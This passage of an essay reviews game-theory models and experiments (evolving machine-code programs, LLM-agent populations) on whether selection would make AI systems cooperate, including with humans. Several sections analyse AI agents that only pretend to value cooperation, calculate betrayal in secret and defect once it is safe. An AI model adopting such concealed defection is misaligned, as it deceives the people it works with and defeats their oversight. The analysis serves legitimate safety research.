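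Leitl replied that the AI needs no such goal. Anything that copies itself imperfectly while resources are limited comes under selection, whatever it wants, and an AI that wants influence in distant places has to send copies of itself there. He was right that selection can act on agents that don't care about it, although it would have no variation to act on if an AI made only exact copies. But his reply does not refute Yudkowsky's point about motives. Even if selection makes cooperation common among AIs, none of them need have fitness as a goal or cooperation as a subgoal.

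The hopeful argument is weaker if agents cooperate only as a means to another end. Yudkowsky pointed out that designers can specify the ends of a sufficiently intelligent AI but not its means, because it will do whatever it thinks will achieve those ends. An AI that cooperated only as a means would stop as soon as it found a better one. Cooperation would be safer if selection had made it an end in itself.

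### Pursuing fitness and following old dispositions

Selection can lead organisms to value a means to fitness as an end in itself, as in Pernar's example of eating. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2002 that people can then pursue such an end without serving its original purpose, as when they use contraception to have sex without having children. They are following a disposition that increased fitness in the past rather than pursuing fitness itself.

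An agent that pursues fitness and an agent that values cooperation can behave identically for a long time. Suppose one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates because it has calculated that this maximises its offspring, and another because it likes to return favours. The two would behave alike until they learned that the next round was the last. The first would then defect, and the second would go on cooperating.

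Dispositions can also change without selection. Yudkowsky suggested that people evolved to argue about each other's motives and so acquired some ability to choose new moralities. He suspected that this ability once mostly produced rationalisations, but gained influence as people accumulated arguments and learned more about their own minds. An agent that can reason about its values may extend its cooperation to new partners or persuade itself to stop cooperating.

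### Two meanings of altruism

Thornley distinguished two meanings of altruism in his reply to the argument that selection will favour selfish AIs. Evolutionary altruism lowers the helper's fitness and raises the recipient's. Functional altruism comes from intrinsic concern for someone else's welfare. The parent and the babysitter in the table are his examples.

| | The helper cares about the recipient | The helper cares only about itself |
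|---|---|---|
| Helping lowers the helper's fitness | A soldier dies to save friends he loves | A babysitter works long hours for money and has fewer children as a result |
| Helping raises the helper's fitness | A parent looks after a child | A trader is honest in order to keep a customer |

Thornley criticised an argument which says that selection works against AIs that lower their own fitness, and so favours AIs that care only about themselves. The conclusion doesn't follow, because caring about others can raise an agent's own fitness. If people keep and copy the AIs that seem to care about human welfare, caring raises an AI's fitness, just as caring for a child raises a parent's.

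A selfish AI could pretend to care. The philosopher David Hume described a "sensible knave" who is honest except when cheating is safe, and who seems to have every option an honest person has, and more. Thornley answered that an altruist can also break a rule to help those it cares about. He added that pretending takes patience and an understanding of one's situation, so people might be able to weed out selfish AIs before they learn to pretend.

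He also considered AIs that put all their resources into copying themselves. He suggested that an altruistic AI could do the same until the competition eased, then spend resources on others. This could work, but while the competition lasts, the altruist behaves exactly like its selfish rivals, so selection does nothing to preserve its concern for others if copying errors erode it. If the competition never eases, nobody benefits from that concern.

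### Motives that others can see

The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that real feelings can be advantageous because they solve a problem that calculation can't. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) explains his argument with the example of love. Someone blinded by love is visibly committed to staying, even if a better partner comes along, so it is safe to rely on them. A partner who stays only while it benefits them doesn't offer that assurance.

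The argument also works in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Suppose some players prefer to cooperate with anyone who shares that preference. If everyone can see who has it, these players can cooperate with each other and refuse every defector, so even a few of them can spread. If the preference is hidden, a player who acts on it loses *c* whenever the other player defects.

When players know each other's preferences, selection often leads them to care about something other than their own payoff. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found in 2007 that selfish players prevail when preferences are hidden and players meet at random, so everyone defects in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Alger and Weibull (2013) report in *Homo Moralis* that a large body of research supports this contrast.

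A visible taste for aggression can also benefit its holder, because others adjust to it just as they adjust to a visible taste for cooperation. Alger and Weibull mention managers whose contracts reward sales as well as profits. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus the number of units they sell in total. If both managers maximise profit, each firm sells 4 units and earns 16. If one manager's contract visibly commits her to selling 6 units, the rival's most profitable response is to sell 3. Her firm then earns 18 and the rival earns 9.

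Frank's critics object that someone could evolve to be in love today and leave tomorrow. Such a person would be another false beard, a mutant that keeps the signal and drops the behaviour. Hoffman and colleagues cite evidence that people can't easily fake some emotional expressions, but say researchers have yet to show this for love.

### Doing what would be right if everyone did it

Hidden preferences can also be partly moral if partners resemble each other more often than they would by chance. Alger and Weibull showed this for a large population of rational players who meet in pairs and don't know each other's preferences. A player's preferences determine what it does, and the resulting payoff determines its fitness. Write π(*x*, *y*) for the payoff to a player who does *x* when its partner does *y*. The type they call *homo moralis* maximises

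*u*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − κ) π(*x*, *y*) + κ π(*x*, *x*).

The payoff π(*x*, *y*) is what the player actually gets, and π(*x*, *x*) is what it would get if its partner did the same. The degree of morality, κ, is 0 for a purely selfish player and 1 for a player who follows Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only on rules that one could want everyone to follow.

The main result is that selection favours a κ equal to the assortment in the population, which is relatedness, *r*, measured when mutants are rare. A rare mutant that does *x* while everyone else does *y* meets its own kind with probability *r*, so its average payoff is (1 − *r*) π(*x*, *y*) + *r* π(*x*, *x*). Players with κ = *r* maximise this expression, so they already do what would be best for a mutant, and no mutant can do better.

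In the prisoner's dilemma with a constant *b* and *c*, switching from defection to cooperation changes *u* by κ*b* − *c*. A *homo moralis* with κ = *r* therefore cooperates exactly when Hamilton's rule holds. Other payoffs can produce partial cooperation. In an example of Alger and Weibull's, two cooperators get 5 each and two defectors get 3 each, while a defector gets 7 from a cooperator, who gets 2. Their formula gives these results:

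| Degree of morality, κ | How often the player cooperates |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | Never |
| 1/3 | 25% of the time |
| 1/2, the value for full siblings | 67% of the time |
| 2/3 to 1 | Always |

When *r* is below one quarter, selection doesn't remove selfish players from this game, because slightly moral players defect too.

A *homo moralis* does not necessarily care about its partner. In the stag hunt, a player with κ = 1 hunts stag even if it knows that its partner is hunting hare. It gets nothing, and its partner gets 1 either way. An altruist who cared equally about both payoffs would hunt hare, because each hunter would then get 1. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's main result and shows how to repair the result. It also finds that if players can settle into equilibria in which they randomise, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour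 as ordinary altruism. Researchers therefore still dispute which kind of moral motive assortment favours.

Selection may not favour either motive over the other. Alger and Weibull found that selection on hidden preferences leads to the same behaviour as selection on fixed strategies, in which players have no preferences. They also note that no type is stable against mutants that behave identically for other reasons. An agent that values cooperation and one that only calculates it are therefore equally fit if they behave the same way and use the same resources.

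### Cooperating without looking

Others may notice when someone calculates. People trust a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper more than one who first asks how many pages it has. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that people have reason for this distrust, because someone who makes amends out of calculation may later cheat out of calculation. Hoffman and colleagues turned this idea into a model called the envelope game.

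In each round, a player receives an envelope that contains the size of the temptation to defect, and she may open it before deciding whether to cooperate. She gets *a* if she cooperates. If she defects, she gets more, either *t*<sub>L</sub> (with probability *p*) or a much larger *t*<sub>H</sub>. Her partner gains when she cooperates and loses when she defects. He sees whether she looked and what she did, and he can end the relationship. If he stays, another round follows with probability δ. His losses from defection are large enough that he would rather leave than stay with someone who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

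If the partner leaves as soon as she looks, cooperating without looking is an equilibrium when

*a*/(1 − δ) ≥ *p* *t*<sub>L</sub> + (1 − *p*) *t*<sub>H</sub>.

The left side is the value of a lasting relationship, and the right side is the average temptation. If he leaves only after a defection, she can look and still cooperate every time, but this is an equilibrium only when

*a*/(1 − δ) ≥ *t*<sub>H</sub>,

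because she now knows when the large temptation has arrived.

Suppose that *a* = 1 and δ = 0.9, so a lasting relationship is worth 10. The temptation is 2 in nine rounds out of ten and 50 in the other, an average of 6.8. Since 10 is more than 6.8 but less than 50, cooperation is stable if she doesn't look and unstable if she does. Looking doesn't directly reduce her payoff in this game, but she does better without the information because she would lose her partner's trust by having it.

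Hoffman and colleagues also simulated selection from thousands of random starting points. Depending on the payoffs and the starting point, players came to cooperate without looking, cooperate whether or not they looked, or defect while their partners left at once. Defection remained stable under all conditions.

Cooperation without looking depends on partners who watch whether others look. If nobody looks, partners who react only to defection do just as well, so they can become common by chance, as unconditional cooperators can among tit-for-tat players. The researchers answer that watching is worthwhile if there is even a small chance that someone will look.

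They also assume that nobody can look in secret. With the numbers above, a secret looker would cooperate until the 50 came along and then take it, earning about 31 per relationship instead of 10. The assumption is plausible for humans, because people hesitate and ask revealing questions when they look, and deliberation enlarges the pupils and speeds up the heartbeat.

### When thinking costs something

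Agents may also cooperate without calculating because calculation takes time and effort. *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (Bear and Rand, 2016) models agents that play some prisoner's dilemmas once and others repeatedly. An agent can respond intuitively, in the same way in every game, or give up some of its payoff to deliberate and find out which kind of game it is in. The amount it must give up varies at random from game to game, and each agent has a maximum that it will accept.

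Write *q* for the share of games that are repeated. Among cooperators, an agent that cooperates by intuition gains *b* − *c* in a repeated game, compared with defecting, and loses *c* in a single one. Intuitive cooperation therefore pays when

*q*(*b* − *c*) > (1 − *q*)*c*, which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

Deliberation saves such an agent *c* whenever the game turns out to be a single one, so it is worth up to *c*(1 − *q*). *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) describes two equilibria, one in which agents defect by intuition and never deliberate, and one in which they cooperate by intuition and deliberate when doing so lowers their payoff by little enough. Suppose *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and deliberation lowers the payoff by anything from 0 to 1. If 60% of games are repeated, the intuitive cooperators deliberate 40% of the time and cooperate in the 60% of single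 games in which they don't deliberate. If 90% are repeated, they deliberate 10% of the time.

These agents cooperate with strangers out of habit. When they stop to think, they consider only their own payoff, so the model explains how agents come to cooperate when it doesn't benefit them, but not how they come to care about anyone. *Why humans might help strangers* describes a similar effect. If being seen to refuse help harms an agent more than helping when nobody is watching does, selection may favour agents that behave as though someone were always watching.

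The model's results depend on its assumptions about cost and population structure. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) shows that with other distributions of the cost, agents can evolve that defect by intuition and cooperate after deliberating, in which case deliberation would increase cooperation. Mosleh and Rand (2018), in *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, simulated 100 agents on networks and found that agents with fewer neighbours cooperated by intuition more readily and deliberated less. An agent whose partners share its strategy gains little by working out when to defect, because they will have worked it out too.

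Experiments on people have given mixed results. Mosleh and Rand cite a meta-analysis in which people cooperated more when they relied on intuition, and a later replication across several laboratories that cast doubt on this. They point out that 66% of the replication's participants under time pressure did not answer in time. They add that a further study, which solved this problem, again found more cooperation under time pressure. But *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* reports that participants cooperated less when a second task occupied their attention.

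### When conditions change

Agents that value cooperation and agents that calculate it react differently when cooperation stops paying. If the chance of another round drops from 0.9 to 0.2 in a population of tit-for-tat players with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, two cooperators now get 2.5 each, while a defector gets 3 from a cooperator. Calculators defect as soon as they notice the change, but agents that value returning favours keep doing so until selection replaces them. If payoffs measure growth per generation and 1% of the population already defects, defectors need about eight generations to make up half the population.

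This delay can save cooperation if the change is temporary. After two generations, defectors would still make up less than 3% of the population, and they would decline again once the chance of another round returned to 0.9. Calculators might not return to cooperating so easily. Cooperation would benefit them again if enough of them practised it, but none would have a reason to start if each expected the others to keep defecting.

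If the change is permanent, values only slow the decline. In the meantime, defectors exploit agents that want to help everybody much more than they exploit agents that want to return favours.

Calculators can also replace agents that value cooperation without any change in conditions. If calculating doesn't reduce fitness and nobody can detect it, calculators do equally well as long as cooperation is advantageous, and their share can rise by chance. The population would look as cooperative as before until the calculators could defect safely, and then they all would. This is less likely if calculating reduces fitness or others can detect it, because selection then works against calculators even before such an opportunity arises.

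### Values as shortcuts

Millidge regards limited computing power as one of the conditions for values to evolve. He calls values "some kind of distilled heuristic of the game theory underlying cooperation". With a rule against stealing, for example, people don't have to work out whether each theft would bring retaliation. Agents with enough computing power could work it out every time and would not need the rule. Millidge thinks they might still cooperate and build something recognisable as a civilisation, but they would endlessly calculate the best time to defect, even though that time might never come.

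Bear and Rand's model supports him on habits. When 90% of games are repeated and deliberating lowers an agent's payoff by up to 1, agents cooperate in 90% of one-shot games. If deliberating instead lowers the payoff by at most 0.1, it is always worthwhile, and agents defect in every one-shot game.

Greater accuracy has a similar effect. Bear and colleagues found that if deliberation is sometimes wrong, agents may do best never to deliberate, because they might mistake a repeated game for a single one and lose the benefits of cooperating. Their formula gives the share of repeated games above which never deliberating is best when *b* = 4 and *c* = 1.

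| Accuracy of deliberation | Agents never deliberate if the share of repeated games is above |
|---|---|
| 80% | 57% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 99% | 97% |
| 100% | No share is high enough |

More computing power may not make an agent's predictions perfectly accurate, since a partner with more computing power is also harder to predict. But agents that predict well with little effort would have little use for a habit of cooperating.

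Values could survive in such agents if their advantage doesn't come from saving computation. A *homo moralis* calculates perfectly and still cooperates, because its goal gives weight to what would happen if its partner did the same. That goal depends on assortment, and more computing power doesn't weaken it. In the envelope game, the player leaves the envelope closed because her partner would notice if she opened it, even though opening it doesn't directly reduce her payoff.

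For powerful agents, much depends on whether others can tell that they are calculating. A person who considers betrayal may hesitate and reveal it, but an AI could finish the calculation before anyone noticed a delay, or do it before the meeting. If AIs can read each other's code, they might detect such calculation more reliably than people do. If they can't, the secret looker's 31 exceeds the honest cooperator's 10, and selection favours agents that only appear to value cooperation.

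## What happens when artificial agents are put under selection

Experiments with evolving programs can produce behaviour that nobody listed in advance, whereas a mathematical model contains only the strategies its author puts into it. These experiments also come closest to what Leitl and Molloy argued about, software that copies itself with errors while resources are limited.

### Programs that can rob each other

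Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, started with 16,384 programs, each a string of 32 random bytes in the machine code of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. In each round, they gave every program 24 units of energy, joined the programs in random pairs and let both members of a pair run at once. Each instruction used 1 unit. A program's chance of running the next instruction equalled its share of the pair's energy, so a program with three times its partner's energy ran three times as fast. Unspent energy carried over to the next round.

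A program reproduces by writing its own code over its partner's. The system has no copy command, but the ability to copy arose by chance from simpler instructions, and programs that had it spread. One instruction, STEAL, takes energy from the partner but wastes a fifth of it. The table shows how a program's energy changes over a round if copying takes 11 instructions and a stealing program takes 16 units once.

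| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Does not steal | 13 | −3 |
| Steals | 25.8 | 9.8 |

In terms of energy, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Yet theft stayed rare in randomly mixed populations, both at every theft size tested and when programs could set the size themselves. "Cooperation" here means only that a program doesn't steal; it still reproduces by destroying its partner's code.

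Thieves that steal too much energy at a time can run out before they finish copying themselves. Suppose a thief steals 16 units with each of its 11 copying instructions. Each instruction uses 1 unit and wastes 3.2, so the whole copy takes 46.2 of the pair's 48 units. If the thief steals 32 units each time, the energy runs out during the seventh instruction, before the copy is finished. In an experiment without mutation, thieves did much worse when they stole 32 units at a time than when they stole 16.

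Programs that don't steal can also build up reserves by meeting each other. By the paper's formula, a program that gains 13 units per round needs 18 successful rounds to reach the maximum of 255. When it then meets a program with only 24 units, it initially runs 91% of the instructions. Jha and colleagues recorded a case in which such a program stopped a thief partway through and overwrote it.

The rules also create assortment, although partners meet at random. When a program overwrites its partner, the new copy gets the partner's remaining energy. A program that steals from its partner first therefore takes energy from its own offspring. By not stealing, it gives up 12.8 units and leaves 16 for an identical copy, so Hamilton's rule favours restraint whenever the copying succeeds. Stealing still has one advantage, which is that the extra energy makes the program faster and more likely to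 finish first.

In a simpler model by Jha and colleagues, the order of events affects whether cooperators or defectors take over. Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma, and one replaces the other with a copy of itself. Defectors take over if the agents' energy after the game determines which one reproduces, but cooperators take over if it is their energy before the game. Cooperators also take over if replication comes before the game, because each agent then plays against its own copy. When the order can also evolve, cooperators take over unless mutual defection increases the pair's energy, in which case they still keep a substantial share of the population.

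### How firm the result is

The starvation limit can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also varied the size and efficiency of theft after making STEAL easier to evolve. Thieves' average share was 21% when they kept a quarter of what they took and 20% when they kept 95%, though wasting less energy should have helped them. Larger thefts didn't consistently hurt them either.

| Energy taken per theft | Average share of thieves |
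|---|---|
| 4 | 11% |
| 8 | 17% |
| 16 | 31% |
| 24 | 8% |
| 32 | 23% |
| 64 | 30% |

Another experiment tested whether theft would be rare even if energy had no effect on selection. It added an instruction for sharing energy and stopped the free supply to any program with more than 128 units. The richer program always ran first in one condition, and the order was random in the other. Programs stole or shared more when the richer program ran first. When the order was random, the rate of theft was indistinguishable from zero. A low rate of theft therefore does not by itself show that selection works against it.

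In one version of this experiment, selection spread theft through much of the population. Theft could raise the total energy in this version because a victim that fell below 128 units qualified for free energy again. Whether selection favours thieves depends on details like this in how energy is supplied.

Jha and colleagues added working replicators and STEAL instructions to random code, each at 1%, and switched mutation off. Thieves stayed below 20%. Neither type was established at the start, so they did not test whether a few thieves can invade an established population of programs that don't steal.

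Letting programs meet only their neighbours on a grid made little difference to theft when all programs received the same energy. When some places supplied much more energy than others, grid populations kept more energy and evolved more complex programs than mixed populations.

Neighbours also did better at a task that required both partners' numbers. A program could add its own number to a constant or to its partner's number. Each program received 6 times the usual energy supply if both solved the shared task, and 5 times if both worked alone. If only one worked alone, it received 7 times the usual supply and its partner received 2. Programs came to prefer the shared task. But they solved it much less often when they had to find their own way to communicate their numbers, so the preference depended on easy access to the partner's number.

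### Twelve language models and their advice

Large language models are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. When experimenters use them as agents in games, the agents usually inherit text, such as a description of a strategy, rather than machine code.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early experiment of this kind. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds in changing pairs. In each pair, the donor chose how many units to give up, and the recipient got twice that number. Agents never met the same partner twice, so they could not reciprocate directly. Donors saw what the recipient had given when it was last a donor, what the agent who received that donation had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

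After the last round, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and all 12 agents in it used the same model. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Only the Claude populations became clearly richer on average over the generations. The GPT-4o populations became slightly poorer in all five runs, and some Gemini populations improved for a while before cooperation collapsed. In the best run for each model, average donations rose by 4.35% per generation with Claude and 1.23% with Gemini, and fell by 1.65% with GPT-4o.

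Even the Claude populations succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation has to start above some threshold, as it does in models of reciprocity. The results fit that explanation, but five runs are too few to establish a threshold between 47% and 50%.

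In another version, donors could spend units to take away twice as many from the recipient. Having this option seemed to help the Claude populations, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. The Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. The option to punish also did not help some groups of students in the sixteen cities.

These results show that outcomes can differ greatly under the same rules, but not that selection caused the differences. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so the increase in giving may have come partly from how Claude rewrites advice. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They also told the agents that the best-performing half would survive, so the agents could plan for selection.

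### Hundreds of assistants

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied selection by imitation in a larger population. They simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant that used one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and had one of two attitudes, "collective" or "selfish". Each model had written hundreds of strategies in advance for each attitude and translated them into code, which played the games.

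In each generation, the users played four games of 20 rounds in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared its payoff with that of a random other user and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other had earned more. A user who switched drew a strategy from those the new model had written with the new attitude, rather than copying the other user's strategy. Users also occasionally changed at random.

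One game was a public goods game with a multiplier of 2. In the collective risk game, everyone received 2 if at least half the group contributed 1 each. In the common resource game, users took from a stock that grew back only if enough of them held back. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in 100 runs. Welfare is scaled from 0% at the lowest possible total payoff to 100% at the highest.

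| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In all three games, large groups became mostly selfish and did poorly. In the public goods game, the payoffs partly explain this. With the multiplier fixed at 2, a contributor gets back half its contribution in a group of 4 but only about 3% in a group of 64, so contributing lowers its payoff almost twice as much in the larger group. Many real shared resources work this way, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of having more members.

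The results for small groups are also less favourable to cooperation than they look. If users copied attitudes without regard to payoffs, about half would end up with each attitude on average. Only 40% held the collective attitude in the public goods game with groups of 4, so selection worked against it there too, though much less strongly than in groups of 64.

Reciprocity is a more likely explanation for the cooperation in small groups than the group selection that Willis and colleagues suggest. Many of the strategies contributed only if enough others had done so in the previous round, and this works better in small groups. Willis and colleagues reason that chance more often creates a small group made up entirely of collective users. But no group reproduced or replaced another, and random groups of 4 are too large for a multiplier of 2 to favour unconditional contributors. The results also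 hardly changed when the researchers raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which should have averaged out lucky groupings.

A selfish instruction doesn't always lead to defection. When the researchers made users more sensitive to differences in payoff, 87% of users in groups of 4 in the common resource game ended up with Gemini and the selfish attitude, yet welfare was 94%, higher than in the main experiment. Gemini's selfish strategies evidently preserved the stock because doing so was profitable. Selection had produced instrumental cooperation, but it did not survive in groups of 64.

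### Rules that compete with their own revisions

In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), two factions of three language-model agents shared a common pool. Each faction followed a constitution, a written list of rules in order of priority. Under the initial constitutions, one faction was to contribute generously and punish free riders, and the other was to contribute little and mislead the rest. For 30 generations, a language model revised the two constitutions in turn, and a search program looked for revisions that scored well against the other faction's current rules.

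The cooperators' score rose from 0.37 to 0.78 and the free riders' from 0.18 to 0.78. The two scores also ended up close together when Kumar and colleagues used a multiplier of 1.2, 2 or 3 instead of 1.5. At first sight, free riders seem to have learned to cooperate because cooperators punished them.

The score gives a simpler explanation. In this game it is

*S* = 0.5*P* + 0.3 − 0.2*F*,

where *P* measures use of the common pool and *F* is the rate of free-riding within the faction. The 0.3 is for survival, which is guaranteed. The highest possible score is 0.8, and a faction can approach it only by using the pool almost fully and hardly free-riding. The search therefore rewarded the free riders' constitution for ceasing to be one. It did not select for the money that agents kept.

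When the researchers instead rewarded the free riders only for lowering the cooperators' score, that score averaged 0.20 in the 21 generations with valid results. The free riders' behaviour depended on what the researchers rewarded. The main result also comes from a single run.

A second game, played on a grid, showed that two factions can evolve side by side without competing. When each faction's score depended only on its own achievements, the two scores were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.09. The supposed attackers improved mostly by building their own projects. Kumar and colleagues then rewarded each faction for the difference between the scores, which gave it a reason to hold the other back. But neither faction could grow at the other's expense and no agent could change sides, so each faction's constitution competed only with other versions of itself.

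### Separating selection from biased rewriting

In genetics, a random mutation usually has no tendency to make an animal more generous. A language model that rewrites a strategy may well have such a tendency, because its training favours some kinds of text over others. The Price equation separates this bias from selection when one applies it to individual agents instead of groups. Write *z* for an agent's trait, such as the share it donates, and *w* for the number of agents it leaves in the next generation, including itself if it survives. Let Δ*z* be the average difference between those agents and the original, and let *Z* and *W* be the population averages of *z* and *w*. Then

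*W* Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*).

The covariance term measures the effect of selection, and the other term measures the effect of changes made when strategies are copied. Suppose the surviving half of a population is no more generous than the half that disappears, so the covariance is zero. If each new agent donates 4 percentage points more than the survivor whose strategy it rewrites, the average still rises by 2 points per generation. From the first generation to the tenth, donations would rise by 18 points without any selection for generosity.

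*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a neutral control, a condition with copying and rewriting but no selection. Each population contained 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. The agents solved one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds and earned 100 units for any answer.

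In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable agents. In the neutral condition, they removed two random agents per round and copied from random survivors. They ran each condition ten times.

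| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in the first market, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection, so selection may not account for the whole rise in the first market. With only ten runs, the 29-point rise was not statistically significant, and it might have been chance rather than bias. Selection clearly had an effect of its own, since final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from that in the neutral condition. However, tokens did not rise significantly more in the first market than they did without selection.

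The agents did not know how they earned money, that they could go bankrupt or whether their answers were right, so unlike Vallinder and Hughes's agents, they could not have planned for selection. The second market shows that selection can change a trait that has no price. Agents that wrote less made more mistakes, so a charge for tokens nearly eliminated correct answers. If cooperativeness is similarly linked to a commercially useful trait, selection could raise or lower it without anyone rewarding or punishing cooperation. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test this, because their agents never interacted.

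A model's bias toward certain rules matters more when selection is imprecise. In Kumar and colleagues' grid game, the search for purely destructive rules failed to keep them destructive when it tested each version in two trials, but succeeded for all 30 generations when it used five. The researchers attribute the failure to noisy scores. Their explanation assumes that the model tends to write productive rules, and selection based on noisy scores was evidently too weak to counter this tendency.

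### Rival teams without selection

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested Efferson and colleagues' finding that repeated play and competition between groups promote cooperation better together than either does alone. Six agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and could leave a match early. In the first condition, they all played each other as individuals. In the second, two teams of three competed for the higher total score, and agents played only members of the other team. In the combined condition, the teams competed and agents also played their team-mates. The researchers ran each condition five times with each of three small models. The table shows how often agents cooperated.

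| Model | Repeated play | Team competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the models cooperated most in the combined condition, mainly because they cooperated more with team-mates. Cogito cooperated most under team competition alone, and Tonini and Galke suspect it did not understand the game well.

The instructions could explain the increase without rivalry having any effect. Agents in the first condition were told to maximise their personal score, while those in the combined condition were told to maximise the group and personal score. Two team-mates earn 6 points together if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. Cooperating with a team-mate therefore always raises the team's total, so an agent that pursues the team's score faces no dilemma.

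Qwen3 and Phi-4 also cooperated more in the first round of the combined condition, before they knew who their opponent was. Tonini and Galke take this as support for the theory. But 6 of the 15 matches in that condition were between team-mates, compared with none under team competition alone, so an agent that cooperated with an unknown opponent had a 40% chance of helping its own team.

This experiment tested how existing models respond to a description of rivalry. No agent reproduced, and the winning team did not replace the losing one, whereas Efferson and colleagues' theory is about what evolves when successful groups spread.

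### What the designs can test

| Experiment | What agents inherited | What counted as success | Competition between groups | Control for biased copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | Machine code | Overwriting a partner | None | Not needed for rewriting; one test made running order random |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Advice, rewritten by a model | Being among the richest half | None | None |
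| Willis and colleagues | Choice of model and attitude | Payoff in the games | None; groups formed anew at random | Random changes favoured neither attitude |
| Kumar and colleagues | Written rules, revised by a model | A score set by the researchers | Two permanent factions | None |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompt, rewritten by a model | Profit | None | Neutral condition |
| Tonini and Galke | Nothing | Not applicable | Two permanent teams | Not applicable |

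None of these experiments contains between-group selection in the sense of the Price equation, with groups that grow, split or survive at different rates. Vallinder and Hughes, Willis and colleagues, and Pilgrim and colleagues all copied successful individuals. Kumar and colleagues selected rules for a whole faction, but each faction had its own line of descent. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether cooperative groups of AIs would replace less cooperative ones, which is the central step in Millidge's argument.

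The machine-code experiment is the only one whose results can't come from human text, because its programs began as random bytes. The language models' training data probably included text about the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games. Tonini and Galke tried to limit the influence of this text by calling the choices "action a" and "action b", but they kept the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Willis and colleagues named both the game and the attitude in their instructions. Cooperation in such experiments may therefore reflect what people have written about these games, and selection can act only on the strategies that the models produce.

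The underlying language models also never changed. Selection acted on prompts, rules or the choice between finished models, so the experiments don't show what would happen if it acted on a model's learned weights over many rounds of training. They also don't show whether an agent values cooperation or only calculates its benefits.

Researchers could test between-group selection by adapting the method that Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler used on bacteria. They would place agents with different prompts in many small groups, let them play a public goods game, and copy individuals within each group according to their payoffs. Groups with higher total payoffs would then contribute more agents to a common pool, from which new groups would form. A neutral version would rewrite prompts in the same way but ignore the payoffs of both individuals and groups. They would also have to run the experiment both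 with cooperators rare at the start and with defectors rare.

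## Whether cooperation among AI systems would extend to humans

In the experiments on language-model agents, the experimenters decided which agents survived. Nobody does this for AI systems as a whole, so anyone making the hopeful argument has to explain why selection would act on these systems at all, and why any cooperation it produced would extend to people.

### How much selection there would be

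In January 2004, Yudkowsky argued on SL4, a mailing list about advanced future technology, that AIs would be under noticeable selection pressure only if seven conditions all held. Perry Metzger answered them one by one.

| Yudkowsky's condition | Metzger's answer |
|---|---|
| Limited resources | No objection |
| Frequent death, which frees resources | Many single-celled organisms have no fixed lifespan but still evolve, and poorly prepared AIs will die when they meet better prepared ones |
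| Competing types with heritable traits | Any change creates different types |
| Substantial variation in those traits | Variation builds up, and even different experiences can give an advantage |
| Substantial differences in fitness | Slight advantages compound |
| Heritable traits that affect fitness | Crucial for DNA, less so for AIs that design their descendants |
| Many generations | Breeders have transformed animals in six to twelve |

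Slight advantages compound, but slowly. A type that leaves 1% more copies than its rivals needs about 460 generations to grow from 1% of a population to half. A type with a 10% advantage needs 48 generations, and one that leaves twice as many copies needs about seven. Breeders can change animals within a dozen generations because they let only a few of them breed, which gives those few a very large advantage.

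Metzger's answer about death is weaker. An organism without a fixed lifespan can still starve or be eaten. If no member of a full population ever died, there would be no room for new copies, and no type's share could change.

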